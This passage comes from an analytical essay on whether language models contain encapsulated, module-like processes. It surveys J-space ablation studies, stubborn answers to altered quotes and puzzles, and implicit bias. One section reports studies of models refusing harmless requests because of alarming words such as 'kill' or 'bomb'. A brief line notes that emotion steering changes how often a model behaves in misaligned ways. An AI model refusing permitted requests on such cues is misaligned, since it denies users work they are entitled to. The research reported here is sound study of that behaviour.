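They then ran fourteen tasks. Even the widest ablation had almost no effect on multiple-choice exam questions, picking the odd one out, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, or finding an answer in a given passage. It pushed Sonnet 4.5 well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with nothing removed, on the following tasks:

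- decoding a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet
- completing analogies
- summarising and translating
- answering trivia questions without options to choose from
- multi-step reasoning
- writing sonnets

Without its J-space, the model retained much more of its performance on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps substituted for the J-space.

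Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, overstates this by describing it as "deleting the J-space entirely". About 25 lens directions are typically active in the relevant layers, and the researchers removed ten at a time while protecting likely next words. The tasks that survived might still have relied on some of the remaining directions.

It is also unclear what makes a task routine. Gurnee and colleagues list recalling a single fact among the automatic tasks, but performance on trivia questions fell sharply. They suggest that automatic processing could be defined as processing that does not need the J-space. This definition is usable, but it makes automatic processing independent of the J-space by definition. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space. A test of modules would need an independent reason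 to group together the tasks that do not need it, and two of these, judging sentiment and predicting a line break, have little in common.

Some computations that look deliberate also seem to bypass the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often a model accepted a conclusion after researchers altered its internal state. Without any alteration, the rate was 46.7%. Swapping only the J-space part of the state left the rate between 45.0% and 46.7%, while swapping only the remainder reduced it to zero. A random change of the same size outside the J-space reduced it only to 35.0%, so general disruption does not explain the drop to zero. Fodor assigned this kind of weighing of evidence to central systems, so it is risky to treat everything outside the J-space as a collection of modules.

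A model may also recompute information that researchers remove. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that pass a text through the same layers several times. Removing a single concept's direction during the second pass of one such model, Ouro, did not make any correct answer wrong, because later passes restored the concept. Removing more of the J-space at once did affect the answers. An ordinary transformer has no repeated passes, but its later layers can still recompute removed information from the text. An ability that survives the removal of a few directions may therefore still use the information they carried.

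### When the instruction is not to think of something

Gurnee and colleagues told a model to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The test resembles asking people not to think of a white bear, which tends to make them think of one. The concepts were 30 famous names and 10 common nouns. The researchers compared the finished model with its base model, an earlier version trained only to predict text, and both copied the sentence perfectly every time.

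The concept reached the top five tokens in the lens at some point in nearly every trial, whether the model was told to think about it or not to. When the finished model was told not to, words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither ever appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model monitoring its own failure, but they did not show that the failure caused the words. The instruction not to think about something could have produced them by itself.

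Naming the concept was enough to activate it, and the instruction didn't prevent this. That finding is more relevant to Fodor's account because it is what one would expect of a mandatory process.

But instructions could partly control the process. In another version of the experiment, when the model was told to "ignore" a concept, the concept appeared in the lens much less often than when the model was told to think about it. It still appeared more often than when it wasn't mentioned, in which case it almost never appeared. "Don't think about" suppressed the concept less well than "ignore", and just mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. The 40-concept test would also have missed moderate suppression, because a concept had to reach the top five only once, at any word of the sentence and in any of many layers.

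The evidence therefore supports a mild form of mandatory operation, in which mentioning a concept activates it and instructions adjust how strongly. It does not support encapsulation. Instructions change what is represented more readily in the J-space than elsewhere in the model, so even if activation there is mandatory, it is still open to outside information.

Dehaene and Naccache's comments prompted a further experiment, which separated producing a word from holding it back. The researchers gave Claude a passage that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They asked Claude either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the later layers of the J-space made Claude less likely to say it in both cases. Removing it from the earlier layers barely affected naming the country,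 but Claude failed to avoid the word about five times as often.

So the model could reach "France" without the early J-space representation, but needed that representation to avoid saying "France". Dehaene and Naccache compare this role to that of the prefrontal cortex, which helps people and other primates suppress habitual responses. If the comparison is right, a response that persists against instructions might result from a failure of control rather than from an encapsulated process.

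### Are the routine processes modules?

Dehaene and Naccache point out that a transformer starts with no separation between encapsulated modules and a workspace, and that its training does not explicitly require one. They say that "such a distinction appears with training". If they are right, this would strongly support the view that training can build barriers.

But the experiments establish only half of that distinction. They show that some representations serve many purposes and that much processing can continue without them, but not how the remaining processing is organised. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not provide evidence that it consists of "clearly encapsulated modules". They are right not to claim this, because none of the experiments isolated a component that does the routine work and measured whether its output stayed the same.

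Other measurements in the paper make it unlikely that whole layers are closed to the J-space. In the middle of the network, the feed-forward layers produced about ten times as much output when the researchers fed in individual lens directions as when they fed in random ones. A small set of attention heads also specialises in copying J-space contents from one position to another. The researchers ablated these heads, the top 1% in the layers where the J-space is active, and the rate at which the model could report an artificially injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. However, the model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they ablated random heads.

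If the layers respond so strongly to the J-space, any process closed to it must occupy only some of a layer's neurons or directions. Dehaene and Naccache note that the J-space is a set of directions in the same neurons that handle everything else, whereas they expect the brain's workspace to rely on dedicated cells with long connections.

The earliest layers are an exception. The lens finds almost nothing meaningful in the first third of the network. If the J-space is empty there, its contents in later layers cannot affect those early layers, but this barrier would come from the order of the layers rather than from training. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the lens may fail to read what the early layers contain.

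Processing that is unaffected by the J-space may still be affected by other things the model has worked out. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, and it is designed to find directions with a consistent effect. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that it favours directions whose influence lasts or grows through the layers and stays similar across contexts and distances between tokens. The lens could therefore largely miss a belief that affects the output differently in different contexts.

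Nanda argues that a concept many circuits use should have a consistent direction, much as good software has a standard interface. But if only one circuit writes a piece of information and only one other reads it, they don't have to use a shared direction. An encapsulated process would probably pass information in this private way, and the lens would miss it. The region outside the J-space may therefore contain such processes, mixed with much else that context can affect.

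### Results from open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's internal state, so they have repeated the experiments on models whose weights are public. Nanda reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and considers the evidence for a shared store of intermediate results compelling. He is less sure of the finer details and suspects some may not generalise between models. On some prompts he examined in Qwen, swapping the intermediate step worked about as well as swapping the final answer, whereas in Claude, swapping the intermediate step took effect in earlier layers.

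The finding that routine processing survives matters most here, and it has been the hardest to reproduce in small models. *JLence*, an independent reproduction published as code, tested four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It reproduced five of six main findings. For example, the lens showed "Paris" in the middle layers for a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. But when the Spanish-to-French swap changed the models' answer about the language, it also made them continue the passage in French.

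Ablation was no more selective. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing a fixed set of J-space directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, and removing random directions reduced it by 31.8%. On routine tasks, the J-space ablation reduced performance by 17.4% and the random ablation by 42.9%. If the J-space were specifically responsible for reasoning, removing it should have hurt reasoning far more than the random ablation did.

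*JLence* attributes the difference to scale and to its simpler way of identifying the J-space. If scale is the reason, writing Spanish can be influenced by the J-space in small models and depends on it less in large ones, perhaps because a large model has the capacity for a separate route. Alternatively, the swap may have been stronger relative to everything else in the small models. Either way, the results show that the architecture does not prevent the label from reaching the process that writes the text.

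Results from larger open models are closer to Anthropic's. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 27B could track which entity fills which role. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at the entity's token produced a deficit of 0.284, well above the effect of removing random directions. Almost all of the deficit was specific to matching entities with roles, and two other versions of the lens gave the same pattern. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found that ablating ten directions in an ordinary Qwen model left 64% of correct answers unchanged, compared with 97% in the control.

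*J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed attempt to replicate the lens on GPT-2, a much smaller model. *J-Space* (2026), an article that applies the lens to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, reports more success. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" was the lens's top token in layers 22 to 24, several layers before the word appeared with an older method that applies the unembedding matrix directly. The article also reviews Anthropic's ablations and judges the separation between routine and flexible tasks substantial but not absolute, because stronger ablations can make the model's text incoherent.

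### Ignoring, relaying or combining

A process that depends on the contents of a workspace may still do very little with them. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, propose a protocol for distinguishing whether a process ignores a message, passes on an answer the message already contains, or combines the message with information of its own.

Their example uses a model with two memories, one for who holds each object and one for where each person is. In the first story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers run the model on the first story, ask where the football is, and replace the first memory's message with the one it produces for the second story.

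| What the receiving module does | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the new message | room |
| Passes on the answer from the second story | kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own memory | hospital |

In four small language models built with a workspace between the modules, the answer was the one in the last row 97.2% of the time with the replacement and 0.4% of the time without it. Two other models shared an architecture and had nearly identical accuracy. Both failed when the workspace was off, so ablation could not have distinguished them. However, one passed on the finished answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other combined the message with its own memory in all 512.

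Another of their results shows that a process can use a workspace without needing it. They gave two models a second route between the memories, so that either route could do the job. With the workspace switched off, the models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers, which would normally suggest that they hardly used it. But replacing the message changed 76 and 134 answers to the combined one, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise. Any ability that survived J-space ablation may therefore still use the J-space, and encapsulation depends on whether a process can use the information at all.

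He and Wu call the J-space a natural next target. Their only test so far in an ordinary pretrained transformer used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had to generate a name and later look it up in a table of codes. Replacing the internal representation of the name raised combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

One of Anthropic's experiments is a partial version of this test. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts that asked for the capital, the language or the continent. The same swap produced Beijing, Chinese and Asia, so the representation could not simply have contained one finished answer for the model to repeat. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the correct new answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength.

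A process that combines a message with its own memory can still be encapsulated in Fodor's sense. The module that looks up Bill takes an input, consults its own database and has no direct access to the other memory, which closely matches Fodor's description of a module. A test for encapsulation would have to replace relevant information that is not the module's normal input and make sure that no other source supplied the original.

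## Do stubborn responses reveal encapsulated processes?

Language models sometimes repeat an answer they learned in training even when the prompt rules it out. A model asked for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy" may still write "fonder". This resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion, which persists however many times a viewer measures the lines, but most experiments on models try only one or two corrections. A correction can also fail for reasons unrelated to encapsulation.

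### Why a correction might fail

Suppose the prompt tells a model to end the quote with "heavy" and it still writes "fonder". There are at least four possible explanations:

1. The process that completes the quote cannot use the instruction.
2. The process uses the instruction, but a strong learned tendency outweighs it. "Heavy" becomes more likely than it would otherwise have been, though still less likely than "fonder".
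3. The model never represented the instruction correctly. For example, it may have treated the prompt as a request for any well-known quote.
4. Developers trained the model to resist such corrections, perhaps because they want it to quote accurately whatever the user asks for.

A process counts as encapsulated from an instruction only if it cannot use that instruction. If a model has been trained to resist an instruction, the process behind its response may or may not be encapsulated. Training might stop the instruction from reaching the process, or it might teach the process to recognise such instructions and discount them, which would require access to them.

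### Measuring gradual change

A researcher can often distinguish a correction that is too weak from one that the process cannot use by adding more cues and measuring the probability of the habitual answer. If that probability is p, then

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds of zero mean even odds, and positive log-odds mean the habitual answer is more likely than not. Suppose the habitual answer starts at log-odds of 4, and each cue against it subtracts 1.5.

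| Cues against the habit | Log-odds, open process | Probability, open process | Probability, encapsulated process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 92% | 98% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 98% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 38% | 98% |

After one or two cues, the model's top answer is the habitual one whether the process is open or encapsulated, so the top answer alone cannot distinguish the two. The third cue changes the open process's top answer, but a stronger habit would take more cues. A habit that started at log-odds of 10 would need seven.

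If the habitual answer stays at 98%, the process producing it may be encapsulated, or the model may have failed to represent the cues. As in the override experiments, a change in the answer does not show that every component is open. With only two possible answers, the log-odds are roughly the sum of many components' contributions, so one head could contribute 4 regardless of the prompt while others contribute −1.5 for each cue.

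### Famous phrases

The example about absence comes from Memo Trap, a set of 936 altered quotes and similar phrases. It won a prize in a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, which McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inverse Scaling*. For each item, they compared the probabilities of two endings, such as "heavy" and "fonder". In most model families, performance fell steadily as size increased, and GPT-4 scored below chance. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt, so they complete the learned phrase instead of following the instruction.

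They measured probabilities, but varied the model's size rather than the number of cues. They also point out that the task is flawed, because a model that favours "fonder" might be starting a longer quote that does end in "heavy".

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that with one worked example in the prompt, performance on each of the contest's inverse-scaling tasks either stayed level as models grew or recovered in the largest ones. This agrees with the experiments in which models followed examples with swapped labels.

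Explicit reasoning has a less consistent effect. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave the old tasks to three models that can reason in writing before they answer. On Memo Trap, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini improved as they reasoned for longer, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. All three improved on a related task, in which they had to copy a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors".

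*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) uses a method that could measure such effects more precisely. It compares how probable a memorised continuation is when the model sees only the opening words and when other text surrounds them. It makes this comparison separately for each passage, since context may make some memorised passages less likely and others more likely. The same comparison could show how much each additional instruction in Memo Trap reduces the probability of "fonder".

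### Puzzles with the trick taken out

A model may write down the changed condition in an altered puzzle and still not follow it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles that closely resemble well-known ones but need a different solution. One resembles Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits, except that the pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence. Another puzzle includes the statement that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and a model dismissed this as a typo.

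The researchers ran several models with extended reasoning on and off. Another language model judged whether the opening of each response reflected the altered condition. These are the results for the puzzles:

| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Reflected the condition, off | Reflected the condition, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 84.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 86.2% | 97.4% |
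| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 89.3% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |

Reasoning made the Qwen models much less accurate, even though their responses reflected the condition more often. A failure to represent the condition therefore cannot explain most of their mistakes. Encapsulation does not explain them well either, at least for the reasoning as a whole, because a model that calls a condition a typo has used the condition, even if only to justify ignoring it.

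Some of this stubbornness may come from training. Real users make typos, so a model may have learned to repair questions that look wrong. Jang and colleagues tested this by telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and that it should follow the instructions as written. On altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording, but it still failed most of the problems.

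Written reasoning can strengthen a habit because each paragraph becomes part of the context for the next. Jang and colleagues compared every paragraph with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, the share of paragraphs resembling the original solution grew as the reasoning went on. In the log-odds example, such paragraphs are cues for the habit. Cutting the reasoning off after 2,000 tokens raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems to 51.5%, but lowered it on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%.

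*TuringSpace* (2026) found a similar pattern in visual puzzles. When models started from a wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen, their reasoning included at least one challenge to it in 89.4% of attempts, but they abandoned it in only 7.5%.

A model may be able to solve an altered puzzle even when its usual reasoning fails. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) consistently improved accuracy on Jang and colleagues' puzzles by adjusting models' internal states at critical moments in their reasoning. The method could not help when a model stopped reasoning before any such moment, which typically happened when the learned tendency was especially strong.

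### Does reasoning help with newer puzzles?

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports results more favourable to reasoning on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, solved 59.7%, and GPT-4o, which does not, solved 29.5%. GPT-4o failed 48 puzzles that o3 solved, and solved 3 that o3 failed. However, these are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Jang and colleagues' comparison is cleaner where they switch reasoning on and off in the same model.

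Clearer instructions again helped only partly. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues added prohibitions such as "Do not make assumptions about missing information" to the prompts of five small open models, and accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. These general instructions did not specify what had changed in each puzzle, and a more specific correction might have raised accuracy further.

The wording of a famous puzzle seems to trigger its usual solution. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that models often fail simplified versions of famous puzzles even if they can solve differently worded problems that need the same logic. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that sound like famous paradoxes. One mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models tended to do better when the researchers added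 more irrelevant material, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise. The improvement was clearest for o3.

A mandatory process would behave this way, but it need not be encapsulated. These experiments did not test whether further information could change the solution once the model had recognised the paradox.

The habit persisted in models from early 2026. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered riddles. People did better on the altered riddles, averaging 80.5%, compared with 50.5% on the originals.

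Memorisation seems to have contributed. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and checked whether it could reproduce the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

Even so, changing the wording had a large effect. Models gave a non-literal interpretation 82.7% of the time for the original riddles and 49.7% for the altered ones. A process that could not use the change would have given such interpretations equally often for both. Fascendini and colleagues sampled ten answers per riddle, so they could detect shifts that would not show in a single answer. The models did not use extended reasoning and were asked for only a one-sentence explanation, so they might have done better if they had worked through the riddles first.

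This is still not a direct test of encapsulation, because "Monday" is part of the riddle, so even an encapsulated riddle-solving process would take it as input. A better test would keep the riddle the same and state elsewhere that it contains no trick.

### Should you walk to the car wash?

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) is the closest match to the log-odds example. It asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Six of seven open models preferred walking, with average log-odds between 2.2 and 13.8. All six had the same top answer, but if each cue subtracted 1.5 from the log-odds, the weakest preference would reverse after two cues and the strongest after ten.

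As the distance increased, the preference for walking weakened gradually, and the six models switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The paper compares these results with answers to a question about visiting a coffee shop, where walking makes sense. It describes each answer as the sum of a preference for walking that fades with distance and a shift towards driving due to the need to bring the car. Over short distances, the preference for walking outweighs that shift.

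But distance is the misleading cue that triggers the habit, and the goal of washing the car is the information that should correct it. When the paper changed that goal, the effects were smaller and inconsistent in direction. The paper therefore gives better evidence that a weaker trigger weakens the response than that these models used the goal properly.

A clearer prompt almost eliminated the mistake in Claude. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports 20 trials of each version of the prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never recommended driving when it saw only the question. It did so in 30% of trials when the prompt added details such as the user's car and where it was parked, in 85% when the prompt instead told it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, and in 95% when the prompt included both.

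*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model was right in all 100 trials of a follow-up run with the reasoning instruction alone. The same instruction worked 0% of the time inside one long prompt and 30% of the time inside another. These small studies counted final answers and did not measure log-odds, but they show that a score of zero can be misleading, since a researcher who tested only the plain question might have concluded that the response could not be corrected.

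### Refusing harmless requests

Models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse some harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, a common test for this, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). An encapsulated process that reacted to "kill" and could not use the rest of the sentence would produce such refusals, but so would an unencapsulated process that gave the word too much weight.

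Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of single words in eight open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They usually sampled ten answers to each prompt, so they could detect gradual changes in how often a model refused. They took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points.

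To find out how words had this effect, the researchers made two versions of each of 96 prompts, one with alarming words such as "bomb" appended and one with neutral words such as "garden". They took the difference between the model's internal vectors for each pair, just before it began its answer, and averaged these differences to get a single direction. Adding more of this direction to the model's state made refusal steadily more likely, and subtracting more made it steadily less likely.

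They then ranked 71,583 words by how far each moved Qwen3.5-4B along this direction. To check the ranking, they appended words from across its range to new prompts. Half of these prompts were harmful, and the model refused the full set about half the time. The lowest-ranked words reduced refusals by 16.5 points, the highest-ranked words increased them by 36.7 points, and the effect rose consistently in between.

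The effect of a word also depended on the rest of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ranked the words once with harmless prompts that the model refused and again with harmless prompts that it nearly always answered. The two rankings correlated at only 0.32, whereas rankings from two halves of the first set of prompts correlated at 0.95. "Bomb" was at the 97th percentile in one ranking and the 70th in the other. This is evidence against an encapsulated alarm that responds to the word alone.

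But some information that looks relevant had little effect. The researchers chose 24 words that they expected to reassure the model, in categories such as authorisation, education and fiction, and appended them to harmless prompts that it had refused. None of the categories reliably reduced refusals, and words about containment increased them by 7.5 points. Style words such as "poetic" and "whimsical", however, reduced refusals by 30 points compared with neutral words.

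In Pylyshyn's terms, refusal is open to context, but it is less clear that it responds in a semantically coherent way. The effect of "whimsical" could make sense, because a whimsical answer may be less useful to someone planning harm. It is harder to see why an educational purpose should count for so little. One possible explanation is that developers train models to give such words little weight, because anyone can call a harmful request educational.

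Stubborn responses may also result partly from misunderstanding. When Qwen3.5-4B refused harmless prompts with an alarming word at the end, it treated that word as part of the request in 98.6% of the refusals. A process with full access to this mistaken interpretation of what the user wanted might still produce a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues turned explicit reasoning off, so their experiments don't show whether reasoning removes these refusals. Adding one word is also much weaker than giving a clear instruction. A stronger test would tell the model that all the user's questions are about software, then compare refusal rates with reasoning on and off.

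### Associations that a model disavows

People can reject a stereotype and still show signs of it in tests that don't ask for their opinion. The Implicit Association Test, for example, measures how quickly they pair groups with different words. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) cites psychologists who describe implicit bias as unintentional, uncontrollable and driven purely by the stimulus, which closely resembles a Fodorian module. The paper found implicit bias in GPT-4, even though the model appeared unbiased on three standard tests.

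A model can show much more bias in simulated decisions than in answers to direct questions. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) asked GPT-4o directly about social groups and found significant bias in 1 of 12 cases. When GPT-4o played people from those groups in simulations, their decisions differed significantly by group in 11 of the 12. The average difference in how often groups made a choice was 0.083 for the direct questions and 0.549 in the simulations, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the largest possible difference).

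This does not show that the model's disavowal cannot influence the associations. GPT-4o gave its unbiased answers and made its biased decisions in response to different prompts, so the disavowal was not in the context when it made the decisions. Training may have taught the model only how to answer direct questions about groups. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) supports this explanation, since it found that alignment training effectively suppressed explicit bias but had a limited effect on implicit bias.

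*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) provides better evidence because it varies how much the context reveals. It hints at a person's group through typical characteristics instead of naming it. When the text left the answer unclear, all eight open models relied on stereotypes more with these hints than with named groups. When the text settled the answer, three models answered accurately with almost no bias, so relevant information can remove the stereotyped answer.

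A fact that overrides a stereotyped answer may not remove the underlying association. Suppose a stereotype contributes log-odds of 1 to an answer, enough to make it 73% likely when nothing else favours either option. If a fact in the text contributes −6, the total is −5 and the probability of the stereotyped answer falls below 1%, but the stereotype could still be contributing the same 1. To detect this, researchers would have to measure probabilities or use facts weak enough that the stereotype still affects the answer.

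*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning reduces implicit bias in some cases but not all. Instructions to disregard something also tend to work only partly, as when researchers told Claude to ignore a concept or redefined "doctor" for Gemma. In both cases, the context changed the strength of the response, which would not have happened if the process were encapsulated.

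### Emotion representations

Looking inside a model can show whether an evaluation itself has changed or only the answer. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper on these results, the model represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other participant's. Strengthening or weakening the representations changes the model's preferences and how often it behaves in misaligned ways, so they play a causal role in its behavior.

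These representations do change with the context. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that they track the model's reaction as a user's scenario becomes more dangerous. When a user says that everything is terrible, the representation of "loving" becomes active before and during the sympathetic reply.

This is some evidence that the evaluation is not fixed, but an encapsulated process could also produce it. A smoke detector responds to smoke but cannot use the fact that somebody is only making toast. Similarly, a process that evaluates danger could respond to every threatening detail in a story even if it cannot use the fact that nobody is at risk.

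To test for encapsulation, researchers could keep a frightening scene word for word the same and vary only an earlier sentence, which would either explain that the scene is a rehearsal with a toy gun or give an irrelevant fact about the building. If the model correctly answers that nobody is in danger in the rehearsal version, but its representation of fear is equally strong in both versions, that would be much better evidence of encapsulation than any of these stubborn answers.
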